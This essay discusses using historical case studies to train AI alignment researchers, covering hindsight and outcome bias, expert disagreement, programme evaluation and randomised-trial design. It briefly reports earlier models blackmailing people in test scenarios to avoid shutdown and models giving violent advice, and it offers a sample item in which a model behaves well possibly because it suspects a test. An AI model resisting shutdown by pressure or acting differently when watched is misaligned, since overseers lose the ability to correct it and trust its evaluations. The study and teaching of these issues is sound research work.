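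New evidence can also make the answer key wrong. Kantamneni's team published more favourable findings a few months before its paper, then described the new ones as "substantially more negative". A teacher who built a case on the earlier findings would have rewarded the wrong prediction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares standard SAEs with a modified design, so even the current key may need changes. Each key should carry a date, and somebody should review it at least once a year.

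### What could an AI do?

*AI-Powered Problem- and Case-based Learning in Medical and Dental Education* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found six randomised trials of AI in problem-based or case-based learning. In the four it combined, AI improved students' knowledge by 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73), which the abstract mistakenly calls a 46% improvement. At least one of the trials compared an AI tutor with ordinary lectures, so its result may owe as much to problem-based learning as to AI.

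There is much less evidence on judgment. Wei and colleagues couldn't combine the results on clinical reasoning because the trials measured it too differently. In one 2009 trial, 36 dental students worked with either an AI tutor or a human one. The AI-tutored group averaged 61.5 for clinical reasoning, and the human-tutored group averaged 59.5. This is encouraging for a field short of mentors, but with 18 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. The AI tutor was also far more limited than today's language models. The review excluded studies of virtual patients, so it doesn't show whether students learn from cases in which an AI plays the patient.

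An AI could do much of the case writer's routine work, such as finding documents from before a certain date and drafting versions for different audiences. A person would have to check every figure and quotation against the original. The AI may also know the outcome from its training, so it could make the warnings in an old paper sound more ominous than they did at the time.

An AI could be more useful as a questioner, because it could press every learner about their own choice at once. It might ask the author of the weak answer what text the standard probes were given, or ask them to suppose that the probes had been given the whole text too. Its questions could give away the outcome, however. To test for this, a programme could give the case documents to people who don't know the outcome and show the questions to only some of them. If those who see the questions predict the outcome better,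 the questions are giving it away.

Using an AI to mark answers is riskier, as GPT-4.1's uneven scoring of research proposals suggests. A list of specific points should be easier to apply than an overall rating, but a person should still mark a sample of answers without seeing the AI's marks. A simple formula can score predictions without this kind of judgment.

An AI could also run experiments that the original researchers didn't. A historical case normally includes results only for the choices the researchers made, so a learner with a different idea never finds out whether it was good. Kantamneni and colleagues have published their code, and *rTaste* suggests that small experiments can take few resources. The learner who wanted to try a second language model could get a result, then have to explain whether the second model made the comparison fairer.

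## Could the cases teach the wrong judgment?

Most historical cases are written by someone who already knows how the research turned out. That lets a teacher check a learner's prediction, but it can also make the outcome look easier to foresee than it was. This is one of four reasons to worry that hard cases might make people more confident without improving their judgment.

### Knowing how it ended

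In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. He gave some students only the account and also told others which outcome had occurred, falsely in most cases. In one version, students given only the account put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that Britain had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, including some on a near-riot in Atlanta and two therapy patients. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

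Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. Those who believed Britain had won rated the relevance of the British officers' slowly learned caution at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who knows that detectors built from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly may notice every warning in a 2024 paper and overlook the successes.

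Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average increase was still 9.2 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. Afterwards, when people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

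Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success by Chen et al. in 2021 (890 people, effect size 0.60) and two later failures. Both failed replications also covered depressive symptoms, so they may report the same study. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen's team also confirmed the bias for the results of scientific experiments (608 people, effect size 0.40), which are closer to what an alignment learner would be judging.

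A related error is judging a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate a physician's decision to perform a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. They knew the odds in both versions, so the death gave them no reason to think less of the decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they shouldn't, but those seven had shown the bias too.

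In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the safe choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So if an AI runs the experiments that a learner rejected, seeing the results could bias whoever marks the learner's reasons.

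The obvious remedy is to mark the reasoning before revealing the outcome, and some evidence supports this. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect size was 0.77 to 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, where each student rated both versions. The studies calculated effect sizes differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But many of the original students said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it whatever the outcome. A marker who has already written down a score may stick to it in the same way. Using markers who don't know the outcome would be safer still.

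People may also be able to undo some of the bias afterwards. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave an outcome a 59% chance when they judged it with hindsight, then 49% when asked to judge it without hindsight. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's result, though people may have guessed that the researchers wanted a lower number.

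A collection also needs cases where a sound decision turned out badly. For example, a team might spend two weeks repeating a surprising experiment, find that the result holds, and lose the credit to a group that published first. If the check was worth two weeks given what the team knew, a learner who recommends it should get full marks. A teacher could also copy Aiyer and colleagues' design by giving half the class a version where the decision works and the other half a version where it fails, then comparing the marks each half gives the team. The teacher would have to say afterwards which ending was invented.

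These precautions should keep hindsight out of most of the marking. They do less to keep it out of the cases themselves, because a writer who knows the ending also knows which facts to include. Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how surprising the past was will test their own rules too gently and see little reason to change them. A set of cases in which every old mistake looks avoidable would encourage that. The best protection is to write some cases before the results arrive, but this can't help with older episodes.

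### When experts disagree about the hard part

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that most alignment plans miss the central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having offspring but produced people clever enough to invent birth control. Soares reviewed the plans of about ten researchers and concluded that most avoided this problem or assumed it away. Some of them replied that he had misunderstood their plans. One gave Soares's view roughly a 20% chance of being right.

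Jan Leike of Anthropic puts much more weight on experience with current models. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reported that simple fixes had worked very well. Earlier models often blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made training data to target this kind of behaviour, which almost disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align a system whose actions people can't understand. But he thinks people don't have to solve that problem directly, because they can build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, make sure they can trust it, and let it work on the rest.

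Suppose learners read about a model that has stopped blackmailing people after new training, and have to say what the team should do for the next six months. One learner writes:

> I would try the same method on three other kinds of bad behaviour. I would keep a third of the test scenarios out of the training data to see whether the fix works in situations the model hasn't been trained on. I would leave much more capable systems to the AI researchers we should have by then.

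Two expert markers could reasonably disagree about nearly all of it:

| Part of the answer | A marker who agrees with Leike | A marker who agrees with Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Fix three more behaviours | Good, because simple fixes have worked and the team can measure progress | Minor, because people can already see and correct these behaviours |
| Keep some scenarios out of training | Good, because it tests whether the fix generalises | Limited, because the model's abilities stay the same throughout |
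| Leave more capable systems for later | Sensible, if the team can build a trustworthy AI researcher first | A serious omission, because this is the main problem |

The first marker might give the answer 9 out of 10 and the second 3. Their average of 6 would represent neither view.

Other researchers fall in between. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are fairly well aligned but that researchers haven't yet met the hardest parts, such as supervising systems smarter than people and training AIs at length on tasks like running a company, which could reward them for gathering power. Hubinger would probably object mainly to the end of the learner's answer. He wants people to work on the hard parts now, partly because they will otherwise struggle to judge an AI researcher's work on them. *The state of AI safety in four fake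 graphs* (2026) is similarly positive about the trend in current models but argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

A programme could publish several experts' answers, with their reasons, instead of a single model answer. Learners would then see that much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will still hold after a large jump in ability. A marker could give credit for identifying that question and for saying what evidence would bear on it. Learners could also predict how each expert would mark their work, which is a good test of whether they understand a view they reject.

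Giving learners several expert answers works well for cases about interpreting an experiment. Leike and Soares would presumably agree that the SAE probes in the earlier case had an unfair advantage because they could read more text. It works less well for cases about choosing a project, because learners can see from the answers what the experts disagree about, but not who is right. Current experiments can't settle the dispute either, because Soares is worried about a change that hasn't happened yet. Whoever picks the experts also decides which views learners will take seriously, and a panel drawn from one company would be a poor choice.

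### Can a prepared case teach people to find questions?

One critic of Arnold's puzzle exercises used the example of Charles Darwin to argue that practice with quick feedback is the wrong preparation for a young science. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he believed, like almost every other naturalist, that each species had been created separately and never changed. No feedback could have steered him towards the idea that species change, because he wasn't considering it. The critic accepts that Darwin tested himself in smaller ways, such as predicting what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and that this may have helped him notice small differences between species.

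The critic also thinks that early science often requires people to stay confused for years. People who feel they must always have a clear goal and a way to check their progress may replace what confuses them with the nearest well-defined question. Another reader largely agreed but raised Michael Faraday as a counterexample, since he got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question.

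A teacher can at least make noticing part of the task. The emergent misalignment case normally tells learners that the model has started giving violent advice. A different version would give them a folder of the model's answers and ask only what seems odd and what they would look into next. The folder has to be large enough. If a question produces a misaligned answer 5% of the time, as the "three thoughts" question did, the chance that 60 answers include at least one is

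1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

With only ten answers, it would be about 40%. Marking should also account for false alarms, or learners could score well by flagging everything. A learner who flags 12 answers, four of them real anomalies, has done well if each flagged answer takes ten minutes to check, but badly if each takes a month. Some folders should contain nothing unusual.

Even this version is easier than research because someone has already chosen what to ask the model. To practise asking stray questions like Betley's, learners would need an hour with the model and no instructions except to find out something interesting about it.

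None of this gives them practice at staying with a confusing problem for years. A programme could ask them to keep a list of what puzzles them in their own work and return to it every few months. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah passes on a related suggestion from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who sees a messy field as an opportunity because it may contain a simplifying idea nobody has found. But such a list is a habit to keep alongside the cases, and it has no answer key. The critic is therefore right about the largest questions, but prepared material can still help people notice anomalies like the one Betley found.

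### Would everyone start to think alike?

Some alignment researchers already worry about how much their reading has shaped their thinking. In a comment on Ngo's *Alignment research exercises*, one reader suggested that the 2014 book *Superintelligence* might have done more harm than good, because it divided the subject in ways the reader then found hard to set aside, such as splitting superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. Another reader tried to develop new ideas while everyone else took terms like "objective" and "reward" for granted, and found that "deliberate unseeing is extremely hard".

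A set of cases could have the same effect. Kuhn thought that shared model problems teach scientists to see new problems in the same way, which is useful once a field has found a good way to see them, but alignment may not have found one yet. Some indirect evidence also suggests that examples narrow people's ideas. Gick and Holyoak's students suggested fewer alternative solutions to the tumour problem after reading the story about the general, and most entrants in the ELK contest, who had read the same report, proposed the same few kinds of ideas. Neither result shows that a shared course changes which projects researchers choose years later.

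Expert feedback could narrow the field further. Olah quotes the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, who said most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and most of his best work began with ideas everybody had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

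Szegedy's experience could also occur if mentors are usually right. Suppose they criticise 200 ideas, of which 12 would have worked, and encourage 20, of which 10 would have worked. If researchers tried them all, 12 of the 22 successes would be ideas that the mentors had criticised, even though the criticism was correct 94% of the time. A beginner with time for only one project should usually listen to the mentors, but if all the researchers in a field of hundreds did so, the field would lose more than half of its successes, so some of them should try the criticised ideas.

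Similar training can also produce similar mistakes. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors, and worried that research done by closely related AI models would lose this protection. The same could happen with people. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

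0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

If they all learned from the same cases and share the same blind spot, it could be as high as 30%.

Some exercises push in the other direction. The reader who complained about *Superintelligence* particularly liked the items on Ngo's list where learners look for another way to set up a problem. In one, learners evaluate a measure of how modular a neural network is, then suggest others. Olah recommends asking where your own research community's taste has been wrong over the last few years, and making the strongest argument for a neighbouring school you disagree with. A case could end with either of Olah's exercises.

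Giving people different cases would probably help more. A programme with 60 cases could assign each learner 20 at random, so two learners would share about seven on average, and it could ask researchers from rival schools of thought to write their own. A few afternoons of such varied cases seem unlikely to narrow the range of views in the field much more than its shared papers and mentors already do. The risk would be much greater if employers or funders used one set of cases to choose whom to hire or fund, because applicants would have a strong reason to learn the approved answers.

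## How could a programme find out whether its cases work?

Programmes that train alignment researchers collect a lot of data about their participants, but little of it is about judgment. A programme that added hard cases might get happier participants, more job placements and more papers without anyone choosing better experiments.

### What programmes measure now

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety, surveyed the 26 people who completed its May to June 2026 round. On average, they rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, and their self-rated competence in reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0. Enjoyment averaged 9.7 in the previous round. The drop may have little to do with the teaching, because the later group had a 40-minute commute and slept in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves.

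Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes a test of a language model strong or weak, including guidance on baselines and statistical significance. Telling strong tests from weak ones is close to research judgment, but self-ratings can't show whether anyone learned to do it.

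BlueDot Impact, which runs mainly online courses, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Its analysis of an earlier course, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, is more careful. The number of participants working roughly full-time on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, but BlueDot estimates that only 20 of them, less than a fifth of the increase, would not be doing so without the course. Even that estimate depends partly on graduates' survey answers.

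BlueDot has also graded participants' projects, which comes closer to measuring judgment. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half the participants completed a project, and that BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42% in the March course. But a good project takes coding and writing as well as a well-chosen question, and the 56% excludes the half who didn't finish one.

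Ryan Kidd reports that participants in a recent round of MATS, the fellowship that tested its applicants' research taste, gave it an average rating of 9.4 out of 10. He also reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, increased research or technical skill came up most often, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. A fellowship can therefore help someone's career a good deal without improving their judgment.

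Publications have a similar weakness, and they also take time. In the 2025 survey, only 33% of respondents from the latest cohort had published since MATS, compared with 83% from one earlier cohort. In an older survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably".

MATS has looked for better measures, with discouraging results. Its mentors rate fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort, to a single overall impression, so a high mark for research execution may mostly mean that the mentor thinks well of the fellow. The average rating has also stayed between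 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts (MATS, 2026). If mentors grade fellows against one another, a whole cohort could improve without raising the average.

Fellows also write a research plan, which reviewers score. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these scores and later publications of −0.04 to 0.08 in three cohorts. Correlations with mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06. These correlations are surprisingly weak, given how heavily a plan depends on judgment. The scores may be noisy, or publications and mentors' ratings may be poor measures of a plan's quality, and MATS's data aren't enough to tell which.

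### Nobody has run the trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of any alignment training programme. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including these three. None had published results from a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised comparison, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit prompted another programme, ML4Good, to publish its own assessment and say it would aim for a comparison group next time.

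Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Most programmes already have application scores, and an evaluator can usually find where people now work from public sources. One person who rates applicants for ML4Good objected that the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, so a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. The comparison also measures the effect of a whole programme, of which cases would be only a small part.

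In the discussion of the audit, another reader suggested that MATS admit people by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections to a lottery for places are reasonable, but they matter much less for a trial of cases. Mentors could keep the fellows they chose, only a few hours a week would differ, and a test of judgment could give a first answer within weeks.

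### A new fact and thirteen experts

Medical schools have worked on a similar problem for decades. One of their solutions is the script concordance test, named after the illness scripts that doctors seem to use. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give guidelines for writing one. Each item has a short case, a possible explanation or action, and a new fact. Test-takers say how the fact changes their view, and their score depends on how a panel of experts answered. An alignment item might read:

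> After new training, a model has stopped blackmailing people in a set of test scenarios. You think the training has made it less willing to blackmail. You then learn that in 30% of the scenarios, the model writes in its reasoning that this is probably a test. Is your explanation now much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), about as likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

Suppose 13 researchers have already answered, the same number as the panel of geriatricians in *Pain Management in Older Adults*. In the usual scoring method, an answer earns

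credit = experts who gave that answer / experts who gave the most popular answer

| Answer | Experts who gave it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| −1 | 7 | 7/7 = 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| +1 | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the panel thinks the model may be behaving well because it suspects a test. The two who answered 0 might first want to know how often the old model, which did blackmail people, mentioned being tested. *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains that several answers to an item may be acceptable, so partial credit makes sense here.

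But the score measures only agreement with the panel. The expert who answered +1 may have misread the item, and a learner who misreads it the same way still earns 0.14.

People can also game the test. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* reports that guessing at random doesn't help, but answering 0 to every item inflates the score. Test writers can limit this by using fewer items on which 0 is the most popular answer. However, learners would then see few facts that change nothing, though researchers come across such facts all the time.

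Scores also depend on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored 985 students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 against doctors still in training, 67.1 against qualified doctors with little experience, and 65.4 against experienced ones. These differences are small, and they shouldn't bias a trial that scores both groups against the same panel. But a programme that recruited a more senior panel each year could wrongly conclude that its fellows were getting worse.

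The five-point scale is also a problem. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* cites a recommendation by Lineberry and colleagues to use three points, because panel members can misunderstand the longer scale. In the blackmail item, one expert might choose −2 because the explanation now seems almost impossible, and another because the new fact seems very important.

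The test's most serious limitation for research judgment is that it gives learners the new fact without their having to look for it. A learner who would never have thought to read the model's reasoning can still get full credit for the blackmail item. Fournier and colleagues recommend the test only for interpreting data, which is one part of clinical reasoning.

### Critical steps and probabilities

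Key-feature problems deal with that limitation better. Candidates read a case and answer questions only about the steps where a mistake would matter most. *The predictive validity of a situational judgement test and multiple-mini interview* describes a three-hour Australian exam for family doctors that contains 26 such problems. Candidates type short answers or choose from a list.

An alignment version could describe a team whose new training has cut a model's false answers from 20% to 10% of all questions, then ask learners to name at most two things they would check before believing that the model has become more honest. The critical step is to check how many questions the model now declines to answer. If it answers only half as many as before, it may be wrong just as often when it does answer. The limit of two prevents learners from listing every check they can remember.

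This format tests whether people think of the missing fact. Most students in the Carter Racing exercise didn't. The format works only if the case writer can identify the critical step in advance, which is easier for a flawed experiment than for a choice between two research programmes, where experts might disagree about which step is critical.

A programme can score forecasts without a panel if somebody has already run the experiment. Suppose a learner gives a 90% chance to each of five results, and four of them happen. With the Brier score, where lower is better, each correct forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 and the wrong one scores 1.62, so the average is (4 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 5 = 0.34. A learner who said 80% each time would do better, averaging 0.32, because 80% matches how often the results occurred. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called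 calibration.

Good calibration isn't enough, because someone who knows only that four in five such experiments succeed can achieve it by answering 80% every time. The Brier score also depends on how well people tell likely results from unlikely ones. To measure that, a test needs a mixture of surprising and unsurprising outcomes.

The score is also very noisy over a few forecasts. If each result really has an 80% chance of happening, luck alone typically moves a five-forecast average by about 0.21, ten times the difference between the two learners. With 100 forecasts, luck still moves the average by about 0.05.

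The test used in a trial could therefore combine three formats: key-feature questions about what to check or run next, a forecast for every experiment with a known result, and a few concordance items where no result exists. The programme should report the three scores separately, because a better forecaster isn't necessarily better at choosing experiments.

### Why one case is not enough

As with doctors, a learner's success on one case probably predicts little about their success on the next. The reliability of a case is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences in people's judgment rather than chance. Given how weakly doctors' scores on different cases correlate, 0.1 is a cautious but plausible assumption for the reliability of a single case.

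Adding cases helps because lucky and unlucky cases partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k similar cases, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 36 cases and r = 0.1,

36 × 0.1 / (1 + 35 × 0.1) = 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.8

Testers often treat a reliability of 0.8 as good enough. If a single case had a reliability of 0.1, a test of nine cases would reach only 0.5. If a single case had a reliability of 0.2, 16 cases would be enough to reach 0.8, so a programme should estimate single-case reliability in a pilot before writing dozens of test cases.

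Medical tests give similar figures. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* cites reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 for key-feature exams with 25 to 40 cases. If a 30-case exam had a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of a single case would be about 0.12. At the Australian exam's pace, 36 cases would take a little over four hours.

Adding questions about the same case doesn't have the same effect as adding cases. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of the MATS research taste test. Both parts use the same scenario, about nanobots, so an applicant with a good idea about nanobots can do well on both. The correlation doesn't show how that applicant would do on a scenario about detecting lies.

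### The trial

Suppose a programme lasts ten weeks and can spare two hours a week. It could run the trial like this:

1. Publish the main measure and the planned analysis before the programme starts.
2. Give every fellow a pre-test.
3. Randomly assign half of them to two hours of cases a week, and the other half to two more hours on their own research.
4. Test everyone on cases they haven't seen, once at the end and again about three months later.
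5. Remove names and dates from the answers, mix the two groups together, and give them to markers who don't know who did the cases.
6. Compare the groups' real projects after six months and a year.

Ordinary research is the right comparison for cases because it is what fellows would otherwise be doing. If twenty hours of research teach them as much judgment as twenty hours of cases, they should do the research, which also produces some results. The comparison is also a demanding test of the cases, since the group without them will probably improve too.

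A two-group trial can't show why the cases work. Fellows who do them may benefit mostly from a tutor's attention, which could be tested by adding a third group that spends the same time discussing recent papers with a tutor. That would require 50% more people, so it makes more sense to add the third group after a two-group trial has found a benefit.

The groups should stay in the same office, with the same mentors, but fellows may then explain the cases to friends in the other group. ARENA's participants, for example, said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. If the comparison group learns about the cases this way, it will improve too, and the cases will look less useful than they are. The programme could ask fellows not to discuss the cases until the last test, then ask the comparison group which ones they had heard about.

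Markers may be able to guess from the wording which writers studied the cases, since somebody who has spent ten weeks hearing about "hidden differences" will probably use the phrase. The programme can check this by asking markers to guess each writer's group. If they are right much more than half the time, the programme should have someone rewrite the answers in neutral language and get new markers to score them.

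Reviewers could assess the projects by comparing each fellow's written plan with what the fellow later did. They could check whether the main experiment had the comparison it needed, and how long the fellow kept going after results had ruled the idea out. Publications are worth counting, but reviewers shouldn't expect much from them, because they matched MATS's research-plan scores poorly. The follow-up may be too noisy to be conclusive, but better test scores with no sign of better projects would be a reason for caution.

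### How many people would it take?

The trial should be large enough to detect a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. This is slightly more than the 0.37 that Alfieri and colleagues found when learners compared cases instead of studying them one after another. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the benefit is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5% threshold for significance,

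people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 98

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

A pre-test reduces the number of people the trial needs, because it accounts for some of the differences between them that existed before the trial. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the trial needs 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 times as many people, or about 50 per group.

An unreliable test increases the number of people a trial needs. With a reliability of 0.5, noise makes up half the variation in scores, so a real difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28 and the trial needs about 196 people per group. A pre-test can't help as much, because two tests that are each half noise will rarely correlate above 0.5.

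| Reliability of the test | Correlation with pre-test | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No pre-test | 98 |
| Perfect | 0.7 | 50 |
| 0.8 (36 cases) | No pre-test | 123 |
| 0.8 (36 cases) | 0.7 | 63 |
| 0.5 (9 cases) | No pre-test | 196 |
| 0.5 (9 cases) | 0.5 | 147 |

No real test is perfect, so 63 is a more realistic target than 50. Reaching it would require each fellow to spend about four hours on the pre-test and four more on each later test, which is a lot to ask in a ten-week programme. If the benefit is only 0.22, the average that Alfieri and colleagues found on tests given on a later day, then even with a perfect test, a programme that gave no pre-test would need about 324 people per group.

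MATS placed about 120 fellows in summer 2026. If all of them took part, each group would have about 60, which is almost enough. Some would decline or miss the last test, so two cohorts would be safer. MATS began moving to three fellowships a year in autumn 2026, so recruiting two cohorts need not take long. ARENA's 26 participants would make two groups of 13. A trial that small could reliably detect only a benefit of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, and hardly any teaching method has an effect that large.

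Small programmes could pool their results. Each would randomly assign its own participants to a group that gets the cases or one that doesn't, use the same tests as the other programmes, and compare the two groups within each cohort. If one programme gave everyone the cases and another gave them to nobody, differences in whom the programmes admit and what they teach could also affect the results. Five cohorts the size of ARENA's latest would give 65 people per group.

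BlueDot has far more participants. Its 2022 course had about 330, enough for 165 in each group. But its courses attract more beginners, so a good result there wouldn't show that cases help people who are already doing research. Many participants might also drop out, since half didn't complete a project in 2024. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they did the cases. Otherwise it may compare the keenest people in the case group with everyone in the other group.

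A delayed start might persuade more fellows to join. Half of them would do the cases in the first five weeks and the rest in the last five, and everyone would take the main test in between. Nobody would miss out, but both groups would have done the cases by the end, so their later projects could not be compared fairly. The follow-up study of law students had the same problem with its final exam. A programme that wants to know whether the cases improve real research has to make some people wait longer for them, perhaps until a year after the fellowship.

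If the trial finds no significant difference, the programme should still report the range of effects that fit the data. With 60 people per group and a pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the post-test, an estimated effect of 0.1 standard deviations would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.36. The result would be disappointing, but it wouldn't rule out a useful benefit.

### Teaching to the test and leaked cases

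A teacher who knows what the test looks like may teach people how to answer it. The programme can reduce this risk by having different people write the training cases and the test cases. It can also test people on cases that resemble the training in subject and format, cases on a new subject, and cases that require a different kind of answer, such as a one-page research plan. If the case group gains 0.6 standard deviations on the cases that resemble the training and nothing on the others, it has probably learned the format.

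Some test cases should also contain no flaw. If the case group catches more real flaws but also rejects more sound experiments, its members may have become just more suspicious.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because each cohort knows people in the next. The programme can put some old cases and some new ones in every test, after checking in a pilot that they are about equally difficult. Suppose one cohort averages 55% on both. If the next cohort averages 70% on the old cases and 56% on the new ones, some of its members have probably seen the old cases. The programme should drop those cases and compare the groups on the new ones alone.

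A single leaked case may show up in the forecasts. If the pilot group gave a surprising result a 20% chance on average, and a fifth of a later cohort gives it 95% or more, somebody has probably revealed the result. The programme can also change a harmless detail in each cohort's copy, such as the number of test conversations. An answer that mentions last year's number almost certainly came from last year's copy.

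If the test cases in a randomised trial leak to both groups, scores rise in both and a real benefit becomes harder to detect. If they leak only to the group taught with cases, perhaps because its tutor also helped to write the test, the teaching cases will look more effective than they are. Tutors should therefore not see the test until the trial is over.

AI models can spoil a test just as a leak can, as MATS found with its research taste test. Fellows should take the tests in a supervised room without AI. Beforehand, the organisers should give the test to several current models, using accounts that don't allow developers to train on the text. If the models' answers show that they were trained on a case's ending, the source is probably public, and some fellows may know the ending too.
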